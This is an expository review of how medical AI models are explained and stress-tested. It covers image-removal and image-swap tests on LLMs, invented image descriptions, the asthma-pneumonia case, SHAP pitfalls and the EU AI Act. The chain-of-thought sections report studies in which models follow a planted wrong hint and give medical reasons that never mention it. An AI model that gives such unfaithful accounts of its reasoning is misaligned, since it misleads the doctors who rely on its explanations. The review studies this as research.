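*XAI in Medical Image Report Generation* (Carvalhido, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues) proposes using explanation methods to choose which parts of an image to alter when testing models that write reports on medical images, but it presents no experiments. It also notes that several researchers treat the generated report as an explanation, which makes sense only if the model's description comes from the image.

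### The right response to each change

Many tests ask open-ended questions, but the answers to multiple-choice questions are easier to compare.

| Change | Right response |
|---|---|
| Remove an image that the question depends on | Point out that the image is missing and decline to answer |
| Remove an image when the text is sufficient | Give the same answer, without describing an image |
| Swap the image for one of another listed disease | Switch to that disease |
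| Reorder the options | Choose the same diagnosis in its new place |
| Add plausible wrong options (distractors) | Give the same answer |
| Remove the correct option | Choose "None of the above", or decline |
| Reword the question | Give the same answer |
| Change an irrelevant detail about the patient | Give the same answer |
| Change a decisive fact | Change the answer, and mention the new fact in the reasons |
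| Add a wrong hint | Keep the answer, or at least mention the hint |

A reordering test can be more informative if it separates an option's position from its letter. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) does this with three versions of the test. The first moves the options but keeps each one's letter, the second moves them to different letters, and the third replaces the letters with labels such as X, Y and Z. If only the new labels change a model's answer, the answer depends on the letters rather than the positions.

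Deciding which details are irrelevant takes medical knowledge, since age and sex often affect a diagnosis. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed patients' age or sex in exam questions, and for most of their models accuracy differed by only 1 to 7 percentage points between versions. Such averages can hide serious errors. Two doctors reviewed 75 answers that had changed after various kinds of edits, and both judged ten harmful. In one case, a model reclassified a patient who seemed to have sepsis as non-urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex.

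### Six stress tests from 2025

The best-known tests of this kind come from Microsoft. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) evaluated six models on six medical benchmarks. Five of their six stress tests took questions from only two of these benchmarks, which are named after the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*. Each question in these two benchmarks combines a short case description with one or more images.

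The first test removed the images from all the questions. The second removed them from 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The fifth test took 40 *NEJM* questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. The table shows accuracy in percent on the *NEJM* questions for five of the six models. It omits DeepSeek-VL2, which did poorly even with images.

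| Model | All questions: image / no image | Image needed: image / no image | Original image / swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 / 67.6 | 66.3 / 37.7 | 83.3 / 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 65.0 | 67.4 / 37.1 | 80.8 / 47.5 |
| o3 | 80.9 / 67.0 | 61.7 / 37.7 | 76.7 / 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 / 66.5 | 58.9 / 33.7 | 71.7 / 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 / 37.3 | 46.3 / 3.4 | 36.7 / 41.7 |

A high score without images is sometimes legitimate. GPT-5's accuracy on *JAMA* fell by only 3.7 points when images were removed, but clinicians judged that most of the questions could be answered from the text. The 175 selected questions are better evidence of a fault. Four of the models scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which was the right response but is counted as an error in the accuracy measure.

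#### What the models used instead of the image

In the fourth test, Gu and colleagues replaced the distractors with irrelevant diseases from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0% when all four distractors were replaced. Many of the questions ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the original options must have contained a clue, which may explain the extra correct answers. The models may have memorised the published question, or the distractors may have hinted at the correct disease by resembling it.

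With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become easier to rule out.

The third test, reordering the answer options, is less convincing. Without the image, reordering lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions out of 175. With the image, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after reordering. Gu and colleagues accept that this rise may be due to chance, but they treat the similar-sized fall as evidence of a shortcut.

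Other reordering results depend on the model and the test. Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the options cut the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, by 38.8 points. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models by giving them worked examples in which the correct answer was always B. The models then chose B on only 1% to 2% of the questions that had a different correct answer.

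#### Swapped images

In the swapped-image test, GPT-5 chose the disease in the new image about half the time. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, the new images came from an internet search and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the drop in accuracy. Doctors' scores on both sets of images would show any difference in difficulty.

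GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o by 47 points on the original images but by only 10 on the swapped ones. This fits the researchers' conclusion that newer models did only modestly better under stress and remained brittle.

#### A score that penalises refusal

Gu and colleagues also combine the first five tests into a robustness score, which treats refusal inconsistently. The first test penalises any loss of accuracy when the image is missing, so a model that ignored images completely would have no penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's penalty is 0.12 and GPT-5's is 0.07, partly because GPT-4o refused to answer more often. The second test, on which GPT-5's penalty is 0.22 and GPT-4o's is zero, penalises accuracy above 20% without the image.

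These results are for models from 2024 and 2025. The percentages may not apply to the several models OpenAI has released since, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

Two studies published in 2026 tested somewhat newer models, from late 2025. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

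The invented findings were often serious. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide or skin photograph. The model often answered "normal", but overall it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and melanomas. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, the model could therefore diagnose a serious disease without having seen an image.

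On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. This ratio overstates the problem because guessing alone earns some points. On the 175 image-dependent questions, GPT-5 scored 37.7% without images and 66.3% with them, a ratio of 57%. Guessing is expected to score 20%, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 38%.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the large models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. A high score on that benchmark therefore does not show that a model can read X-rays. The small model also wrote convincing descriptions of X-rays it had never received, so a fluent report cannot be taken as an explanation of how a model reached its findings.

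### When the correct answer is missing

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested whether 17 models, including GPT-5.2, would decline to choose a diagnosis when every one offered was wrong. They replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance", and told the models to choose that replacement if they had ruled out the other options.

On difficult real cases from *JAMA* with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose "I don't know" in only 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%, even though the medical content was the same. In the remaining cases it chose a wrong diagnosis. Larger models generally found the correct answer more often, but their ability to decline did not improve as quickly.

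Exam questions nearly always have a correct option, so models trained on them may have learned to choose an option even when all are wrong. That would explain the behaviour but not make it safe in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not have occurred to anyone yet.

Rewording can also lower scores. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrasing common benchmark questions significantly reduced the performance of 34 LLMs.

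### Could these changes happen in practice?

In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies available by September 2025. They counted a test as plausible if a clinician could ask the question, or provide the information, in routine work. A test with wrong information could still count, because real notes contain mistakes.

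Only 11 of the 33 studies (33%) met this standard in all their tests. Another three mixed plausible and implausible tests, and 19 used only implausible ones. Of these, 15 tried to deceive the model in ways that would not occur in routine care, for instance with hidden instructions in an image. Three used artificial formats, such as replacing medical terms with the word "MASK", and one swapped the patient's sex.

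Medical experts took part in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those 19 were plausible. Nearly all the studies tested isolated questions, whereas doctors revise a diagnosis as new results arrive.

An implausible test can reveal a real weakness, but it does not show how often that weakness would affect patients. Passing such a test also does not show that a model can handle an incomplete history or a colleague's mistaken suggestion. Chang and colleagues want both implausible and realistic tests. Deliberate attacks matter for security even if no doctor would make one.

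Some of their classifications are debatable, and they acknowledge that their three categories are preliminary. They count Safrai's 2024 test of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice as intentional misrepresentation, although small talk is common in consultations. Removing an image is more realistic than it seems, because uploads do fail.

### Do the stated reasons match the real cause?

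Many LLMs write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. This reasoning can be medically plausible without showing what determined the answer.

#### Planting a hint

The clearest test is to add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether it is mentioned in the response. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a hint that a wrong option was correct.

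| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points |

GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half the cases, but followed it about as often as the other two. A doctor reading the explanations from GPT-5 or Gemini would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the hint had led to that answer.

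The models often followed the hint, which is unsurprising because developers train them to follow users' instructions and the hint stated outright that an option was correct. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse. The researchers used an automatic rule to search for mentions of the hint, which may have missed subtle ones.

#### Removing the evidence

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the part of the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then replaced one quotation at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

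This is weaker evidence that the reasons are unfaithful, because a case description often contains several signs of the same disease, and the answer can stay the same when any one of them is removed. Similarly, the invented pneumonia model still predicted 60% after the tester erased the hospital's marker. Chang and colleagues would also classify such a placeholder as an artificial format.

The researchers conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, based on comparing the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. However, overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. GPT-5 initially answered only about eight questions wrong, so its share of corrected answers is based on very few cases.

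#### Changing a fact

Xu and colleagues changed facts in the questions, for instance from "mild" to "severe", or from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". They checked whether each model's reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. The table shows the average for 11 models with published weights. The 7.6% and 16.6% were calculated by subtraction from the figures they report.

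| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the 72.9%, which they call the chain-decoupling rate. Some of these cases are clearly faults. In one, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, and the model's reasoning still discussed the acute form. But the doctors found that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits they reviewed, and a good explanation need not mention a change that makes no difference to the answer.

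The 16.6% is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. These models did not choose their words at random, so the edit must have caused the new answer, yet the reasoning did not mention the new detail. Two of the 11 models account for nearly half of this share, and one of them, Meditron-7B, answered only 24% of the original questions correctly.

#### Corrupting the reasoning

In another test, Xu and colleagues deleted, reordered or altered steps in a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. The models still had the question, however, so they may have worked out the answer again. The result shows that they did not need the original reasoning, but they may still have used it when it was intact.

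Writing out the reasoning also did not reliably improve the answers. For nine of the models, the median difference from answering directly was −0.4 points. Guo and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points on three benchmarks with three distractors, although it made their 17 models somewhat more likely, on average, to decline to answer.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what did determine it. Decorative reasoning can still help a doctor check an answer. Most of their evidence is about small models. For the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, they stored only the answers to the altered questions, so they could not check whether the reasoning mentioned the changes.

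All these experiments infer the cause of a model's answer without examining its internal workings. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses a similar method and describes it as a test of sensitivity, not a view of the model's inner mechanism.

An LLM can also state what would change its answer, for example that it would no longer diagnose pneumonia if the X-ray were clear. A tester can check this more easily than a general account of the model's reasoning, by making the change and asking again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the ability to name a realistic change as separate from faithfulness, which concerns whether the facts the model cites support its current answer.

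## Does a plausible explanation show that a model is scientifically sound?

Even if a clinical model relies on features that make clinical sense and keeps working when the inputs or the hospital change, concluding that it has learned something true about the disease requires four further claims. A developer may draw this conclusion after explaining and stress-testing the model, and a manufacturer might offer the same argument to regulators as evidence of a valid clinical association.

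1. The explanation is faithful. If it misdescribes the model, its good sense is irrelevant.
2. The model uses the features sensibly, which a list of important features cannot show.
3. The relation exists among the patients as well as in this one model. Another model with the same accuracy may rely on something else.
4. The relation would survive the model's use. Medical records show what happened to patients under the care they received, and a model may change that care.

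Researchers can use response curves to check the direction of an effect, and retraining to see whether other models show it too. The claim about care is harder to check because training and test patients have usually received the same kind of care.

A relation between a feature and an outcome can also be "true about the disease" in two senses. It has predictive validity if it helps to forecast the outcome in the intended setting, and causal validity if changing the feature would change the outcome. Nicotine-stained fingers, for example, predict lung cancer, but cleaning them would not prevent it.

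### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

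A less accurate system, which learned readable if-then rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said it was probably a real pattern in the data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

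Some invented numbers show the difficulty.

| | Risk of death with usual care | Risk of death if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 6% | 25% |
| No asthma | 11% | 13% |

The records contain the figures in the middle column, so an accurate model learns that asthma lowers the risk from 11% to 6%. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the figures in the last column.

Ordinary checks would not have exposed the problem. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so using asthma as a predictor would raise the AUROC. Testing at a second hospital with the same admission policy would confirm the pattern, and a faithful explanation would show it correctly. The pattern was real and useful for prediction, but unsafe as a guide to care. It would be suitable for other purposes, such as forecasting how many admitted patients will die next month.

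The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

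Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used 14,199 patients from the same research, of whom 1,542 had died, to train and test an early form of the explainable boosting machine. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

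The intensive-care story is itself a plausible explanation that the 2015 paper does not test. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If early arrival accounts for part of the lower risk, that part might remain without intensive care. He also notes that collecting the right data would be unethical because it would mean withholding treatment from patients doctors consider to be in danger.

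### When the explanation looks sensible

If intensive care had been less effective and 13% of the patients with asthma had died instead of 6%, the model would have learned that asthma raises the risk of death slightly, from 11% to 13%. A doctor reviewing the model would have approved it, even though a patient with asthma who is sent home would still have a 25% risk.

The asthma rule attracted attention only because treatment had reversed the direction of the effect. If treatment only reduces an effect, the model looks medically correct and can be just as dangerous. This could apply to any condition that doctors treat more aggressively than others. In Caruana's model, cancer raises the predicted risk considerably, as one would expect, but we cannot tell from the model how much higher the risk would be with less treatment.

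The repair has the same limitation. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Without the term, the model treats a patient with asthma like a similar patient without asthma and predicts a risk of 11%, less than half the patient's risk if sent home. Redrawing the term corrects the direction of the effect, but whoever redraws it has to choose the size because it cannot be estimated from the data.

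People can also easily invent a plausible story after seeing a result. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Risk appears to fall after 100, which could reflect overfitting (the model fitting chance details of the data) or unusually healthy survivors. The researchers warn that they cannot yet tell which of these details are real. A reader who saw only the jump at 67 and the story about retirement might mistake that story for a finding.

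### Description and causal explanation

*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) argues that "explainable AI" is a misleading name. It uses the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between three purposes of a statistical model. Description summarises patterns in data, prediction estimates outcomes for new patients, and explanation identifies causes. Most clinical models are used for prediction. An "explanation" of such a model describes the patterns it learned from its data, so it counts as description.

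Carriero and colleagues illustrate this with simulated patients, whose causes of illness they had chosen. They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients with suspected kidney disease. Its four features were smoking, hypertension, age and whether the patient had an insulin prescription. On another 100,000 simulated patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and was well calibrated. SHAP still gave a misleading picture of the causes in three ways.

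| Feature | Its role in the simulation | Result from SHAP | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease | Least important feature | Smoking adds little once hypertension is known |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk | All the patients were in hospital |
| Insulin | No effect | Most important feature | Insulin marks diabetes, which nobody recorded |

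Old people can have a higher risk of kidney disease than young people in the population but a lower risk among hospital patients. Suppose 1% of young people and 5% of old people have kidney disease, and 80% of those with the disease are in hospital. Of those without it, 2% of the young and 20% of the old are in hospital for other reasons. Out of 1,000 young people, about 28 are in hospital, and 8 of them (29%) have kidney disease. Out of 1,000 old people, 230 are in hospital, and 40 of them (17%) have it. Statisticians call this collider bias, because age and the disease both lead to a hospital stay, and the data include only people who have had one.

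A doctor who relied on plausibility could easily misjudge this model. The negative effect of age is correct for the hospital patients the model is meant for, even though it looks like an error. The importance of insulin may look reasonable, since people with diabetes often have kidney problems, but stopping their insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make them worse. Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations can be a poor way to judge face validity (whether a model looks right to experts) and a poor basis for advising patients. They extend this conclusion to models that people can read directly. In an ordinary regression, the assumptions needed to interpret an effect causally typically hold for at most one variable, such as a treatment.

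The simulation shows that these problems can occur in an accurate model, but not how often they do, because the researchers built all three into the data. Their conclusion about face validity goes a little too far. The negative effect of age does not justify rejecting the model for hospital use, but it is a good reason to ask how patients came to be in the data. The answer would give a family doctor grounds not to use the model.

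### The dispute over whether clinical models need explanations

Researchers have argued for years about whether a hospital should use a model that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither agreement nor a trend over time.

#### The case against requiring explanations

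They identify Alex John London as the leading voice for putting accuracy first. In 2019 he argued that medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, and that rigorous testing is frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results. Lithium, for example, stabilises mood, but the reason remains uncertain. Conversely, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Preferring a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can therefore lead to avoidable deaths.

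Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, focus on the explanation methods themselves and describe failures that can cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people hope explanations will achieve, and caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable.

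*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds two psychological risks. People find it hard to avoid reading explanations as causal. Doctors may trust a model too much when its explanation agrees with what they already believe (confirmation bias), or wrongly dismiss a good model when its explanation conflicts with medical knowledge, as could happen with the simulated effect of age. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on impact studies, which measure how a model affects the decisions doctors and patients make together.

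However, validation on existing records would not have revealed the harm in the asthma case. Only a study in which the model influenced care could have done so, and some patients might have died by then.

#### The case for explanations

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They agree that explanations cannot replace clinical evaluation, and that an explanation supports causal conclusions only if the model itself is causal. But they see no need to choose between evaluating a model and understanding it.

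Cinà and colleagues think it unwise to start many clinical trials of tools whose workings nobody knows, because trials are slow and expensive, their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, and their results can soon be out of date. Most trials of new drugs also fail. If explanations show that a model is clinically implausible, developers can discard it before it reaches patients. Explanations can also suggest which patient characteristics investigators should balance between the two arms of a trial.

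Explanations may also help staff control a model after a trial. A model can become unreliable when its input data change, and a hospital network can quickly spread the problem to many patients. Validation shows only how the model performed at one time, so staff need a way to notice when it starts to go wrong. An explanation might show a clinician, for example, that the model treats a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Cinà and colleagues think explanations are more useful for this with health records than with images, because glucose has a clear meaning, whereas a model that highlights a kidney in a scan may be responding to something else. They also reject the comparison with drugs, since hospitals already require trained specialists to control the failures of complex equipment such as X-ray machines.

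They admit that users misread explanations, but point out that many researchers also misread *p*-values, and nobody takes that as a reason to abandon significance tests. They propose better training and tools.

#### Weighing the two

The argument about control shows why staff need to be able to inspect a model, but not that current methods let them do so. An unfaithful explanation could give them a false sense of control. Inspection has clearly helped in some cases, such as the pneumonia model, whose curve for heart rate did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. Caruana's team investigated and found no recorded heart rates in that range. The records showed a zero for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal. An AUROC would not have revealed this. But the researchers were reading the model's own curves, which are exact, so the example supports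 the use of readable models more than it supports SHAP or heatmaps.

A trial's overall result can also mask a harm that someone reading the model would spot. Suppose each arm has 2,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and the model sends 50 of those home. At the risks in the invented table, about nine or ten more of them die. If better decisions about the other patients save 15 lives, the trial shows a net benefit, and the hospital keeps sending patients with asthma home.

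Whether to discard implausible models before a trial is harder to judge, because the benefit depends on how often reviewers are right. If 20 of 100 candidate models are unsound, and reviewers reject 60% of the unsound models and 20% of the sound ones, they remove 12 unsound models but also 16 sound ones. The share of unsound models among those left falls from 20% to 11%. The disagreement about face validity depends on these rejection rates, which neither Cinà's team nor Carriero's estimates.

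A reviewer can resolve some of the conflict by investigating what caused an odd explanation. The doctors in the pneumonia project used their knowledge of hospital practice to work out where the asthma rule came from, rather than dismissing it as a mistake or accepting it as a fact about asthma. From this, the researchers learned that the pattern was probably real and that the model was unsafe.

### When a model can teach something about a disease

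*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between studying a model to audit it and studying it to learn from it. An auditor distrusts the model and compares it with what is already known, while a scientist trusts it enough to learn something new from it. In the argument at the start of this section, the developer mixes the two by accepting the model because its features agree with medical knowledge, and then presenting those features as knowledge gained from the model. Such agreement can raise confidence in the model, but it adds little to medical knowledge.

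Learning from a model is still possible under certain conditions. The first is that the question must be one that the best possible model could answer. For a model that predicts death, this ideal model *m* would give the true share of deaths among patients with any given set of features. It can therefore answer questions about associations. The average risk among patients whose potassium is *z*, for instance, is the average of the ideal model's predictions for those patients:

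$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j=z]=\mathbb{E}\big[m(X)\mid X_j=z\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and $X_j$ is potassium. A real model can only approximate the answer, and to do so it must be close to the ideal model. A high AUROC is not enough to guarantee that.

The data must also be realistic. The formula averages only over patients who have that potassium value, so it avoids the impossible patients that partial dependence can create. Such cases are useful in an audit of what the model does, but they can mislead a scientist who wants to learn about patients. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend conditional methods for this purpose, although marginal SHAP values are preferred in validation.

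A causal conclusion requires still more. One case in which it works is when partial dependence equals the effect of setting the feature to *z*:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_j=z)]=\mathbb{E}_{X_{-j}}\big[m(z,X_{-j})\big]$$

The right-hand side is the partial dependence of the ideal model, where $X_{-j}$ denotes all the other features. The two sides are equal if the other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, this means they must account for everything that influences both the feature and the outcome, and must not include consequences of the feature.

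Carriero's simulated model fails this test for smoking, insulin use and age. Hypertension is a consequence of smoking, so including it hides part of smoking's effect. Diabetes influences both insulin use and kidney disease, but the model omits it. The model fails for age because the researchers selected patients by a hospital stay, which is partly a consequence of the disease. SHAP and partial dependence cannot reveal any of these failures, because detecting them requires someone to know or assume what causes what in the process that produced the data.

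### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Two models can be almost equally accurate and still disagree about the disease. Suppose doctors want to predict the severity of an illness from creatinine and urea, two blood tests of kidney function. Both are on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. In truth, severity equals creatinine plus random variation with a variance of 1. Model A predicts severity from creatinine alone, and model B uses the average of the two tests. Model B's additional mean squared error is

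$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(C-\frac{C+U}{2}\right)^2\right]=\frac{2-2\times 0.95}{4}=0.025$$

where *C* is creatinine and *U* is urea. The total errors are 1.000 for A and 1.025 for B, and a few hundred test patients would often be too few to show which is better. A doctor would find both models plausible. But model A gives urea no role and model B gives it half the credit, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong about the disease.

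Choosing the model that tolerates noise better can mean choosing the one with the wrong account of the disease. If each measurement has an extra random error with a variance of 0.1, model A's error rises to 1.100, but model B's rises only to 1.075, because averaging two measurements cancels some of the noise. Model B has the wrong account of the disease, though it might still be the right choice for making predictions from noisy blood tests.

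Models of the pneumonia data disagree in a similar way. Caruana and colleagues also fitted a version of their model with smooth curves, and its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. Its age curve misses details such as the jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers think the extra detail in the original version is probably real because it improves accuracy, but the improvement is only about 0.01 in AUROC and does not show which details are real. They also warn that retraining the model with a feature added or removed would change the curves of some other features.

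A partial remedy is to report how much the answer varies between models. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with school records from Portugal, using a neural network that predicts mathematics grades to study how they relate to grades in Portuguese, which run from 0 to 20. Models with similar accuracy gave different curves for this relationship. The researchers retrained the model on resampled data and drew a band around the curve that allowed for this variation. The band was narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there were few students. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the trained models.

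Such a band is trustworthy only if the training method finds the ideal model on average, and nobody can test that. A method with a built-in error will repeat it every time. Fifty logistic regressions trained on resampled intensive-care data, for example, would all miss the danger at at least one end of the temperature range.

Agreement between different types of model is better but still limited evidence. The rule-based system, the logistic regression and Caruana's later model all learned that asthma lowers the risk, so the pattern was probably in the data. Their agreement doesn't explain why it was there.

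### What evidence would settle the matter

The right evidence depends on which claim the developer wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model predicts well in this hospital | Validation on new patients there |
| The relation does not depend on one way of treating patients | Data from places or periods with different care |
| Changing the feature would change the outcome | A randomised trial, or an observational study designed to estimate that effect |
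| The feature acts through a particular mechanism | Laboratory experiments, then studies in people |
| Patients do better when clinicians use the model | A prospective trial of care with and without it |

Randomised experiments are generally the strongest evidence about causes. To find out whether sedatives contribute to infection in intensive care, for example, researchers could randomly assign suitable patients to lighter or deeper sedation. Where randomisation would be unethical, as it would be if it meant sending patients with asthma home, they could compare similar patients at hospitals with different admission policies. They would have to state which differences between the patients they had accounted for, and the comparison would be impossible if every hospital admitted everyone with asthma, because the records would include no one with asthma who was sent home. Carriero and colleagues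 also mention models designed to predict a patient's risk under a specified treatment. The pneumonia project needed this kind of prediction to address what would happen to a patient who stayed out of hospital.

Biological experiments can test a mechanism that an explanation suggests. If a cancer model relies heavily on the activity of one gene, researchers can switch the gene off in cells or animals and see whether the tumour grows more slowly. This is a good use of explanations, but a mechanism that works in the laboratory may not help patients. In a large trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high doses of beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group, although many people had expected beta-carotene to protect against the disease. The investigators stopped the trial early.

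A prospective trial tests whether a model helps, but its result may not carry over to another hospital as readily as the result of a drug trial. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many photographs taken in a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. They reply that this kind of weakness is visible from how developers built and tested a model, and that a model with a sensible explanation can generalise just as badly.

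Explanations can still make a trial safer. If an explanation shows before the trial that a model lowers the predicted risk for patients with asthma, investigators can exclude those patients or monitor their deaths separately throughout the trial.

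## What do regulators ask for, and what do published studies do?

From August 2028, a European Union law will require manufacturers of most medical AI to make it robust and give users enough information to interpret its output. Most other documents on the subject, including those from American, Canadian and British regulators, only make recommendations. In a recent review of brain-tumour models, most studies reported neither an explanation method nor a robustness test.

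### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act deals with explanation and robustness in separate articles. Article 13, on transparency, requires that users be able to interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". The article names no explanation method, so a manufacturer could probably comply without SHAP values or heatmaps.

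According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. It must also resist attacks, such as tampering with the training data.

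Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased output influences later input. For example, if a death-risk model's warnings lead to treatment that saves patients, retraining on their records could recreate the asthma problem.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not say how much performance may fall, or under what kind of change. One manufacturer could test a blood-pressure model with random noise and another with a badly calibrated monitor, and both could call their models robust. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

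Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail, but they are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites this delay as one reason for amending the Act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Most AI-enabled devices will fall under these rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most diagnostic and decision-support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not be covered.

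The AI Act applies in addition to device law. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Instead, the amended Act lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework. The duties that apply in 2028 may therefore be narrower than those now in Articles 13 and 15.

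### Recommendations from American, Canadian and British regulators

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant patient groups, and plan how to monitor the device after release. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even when final.

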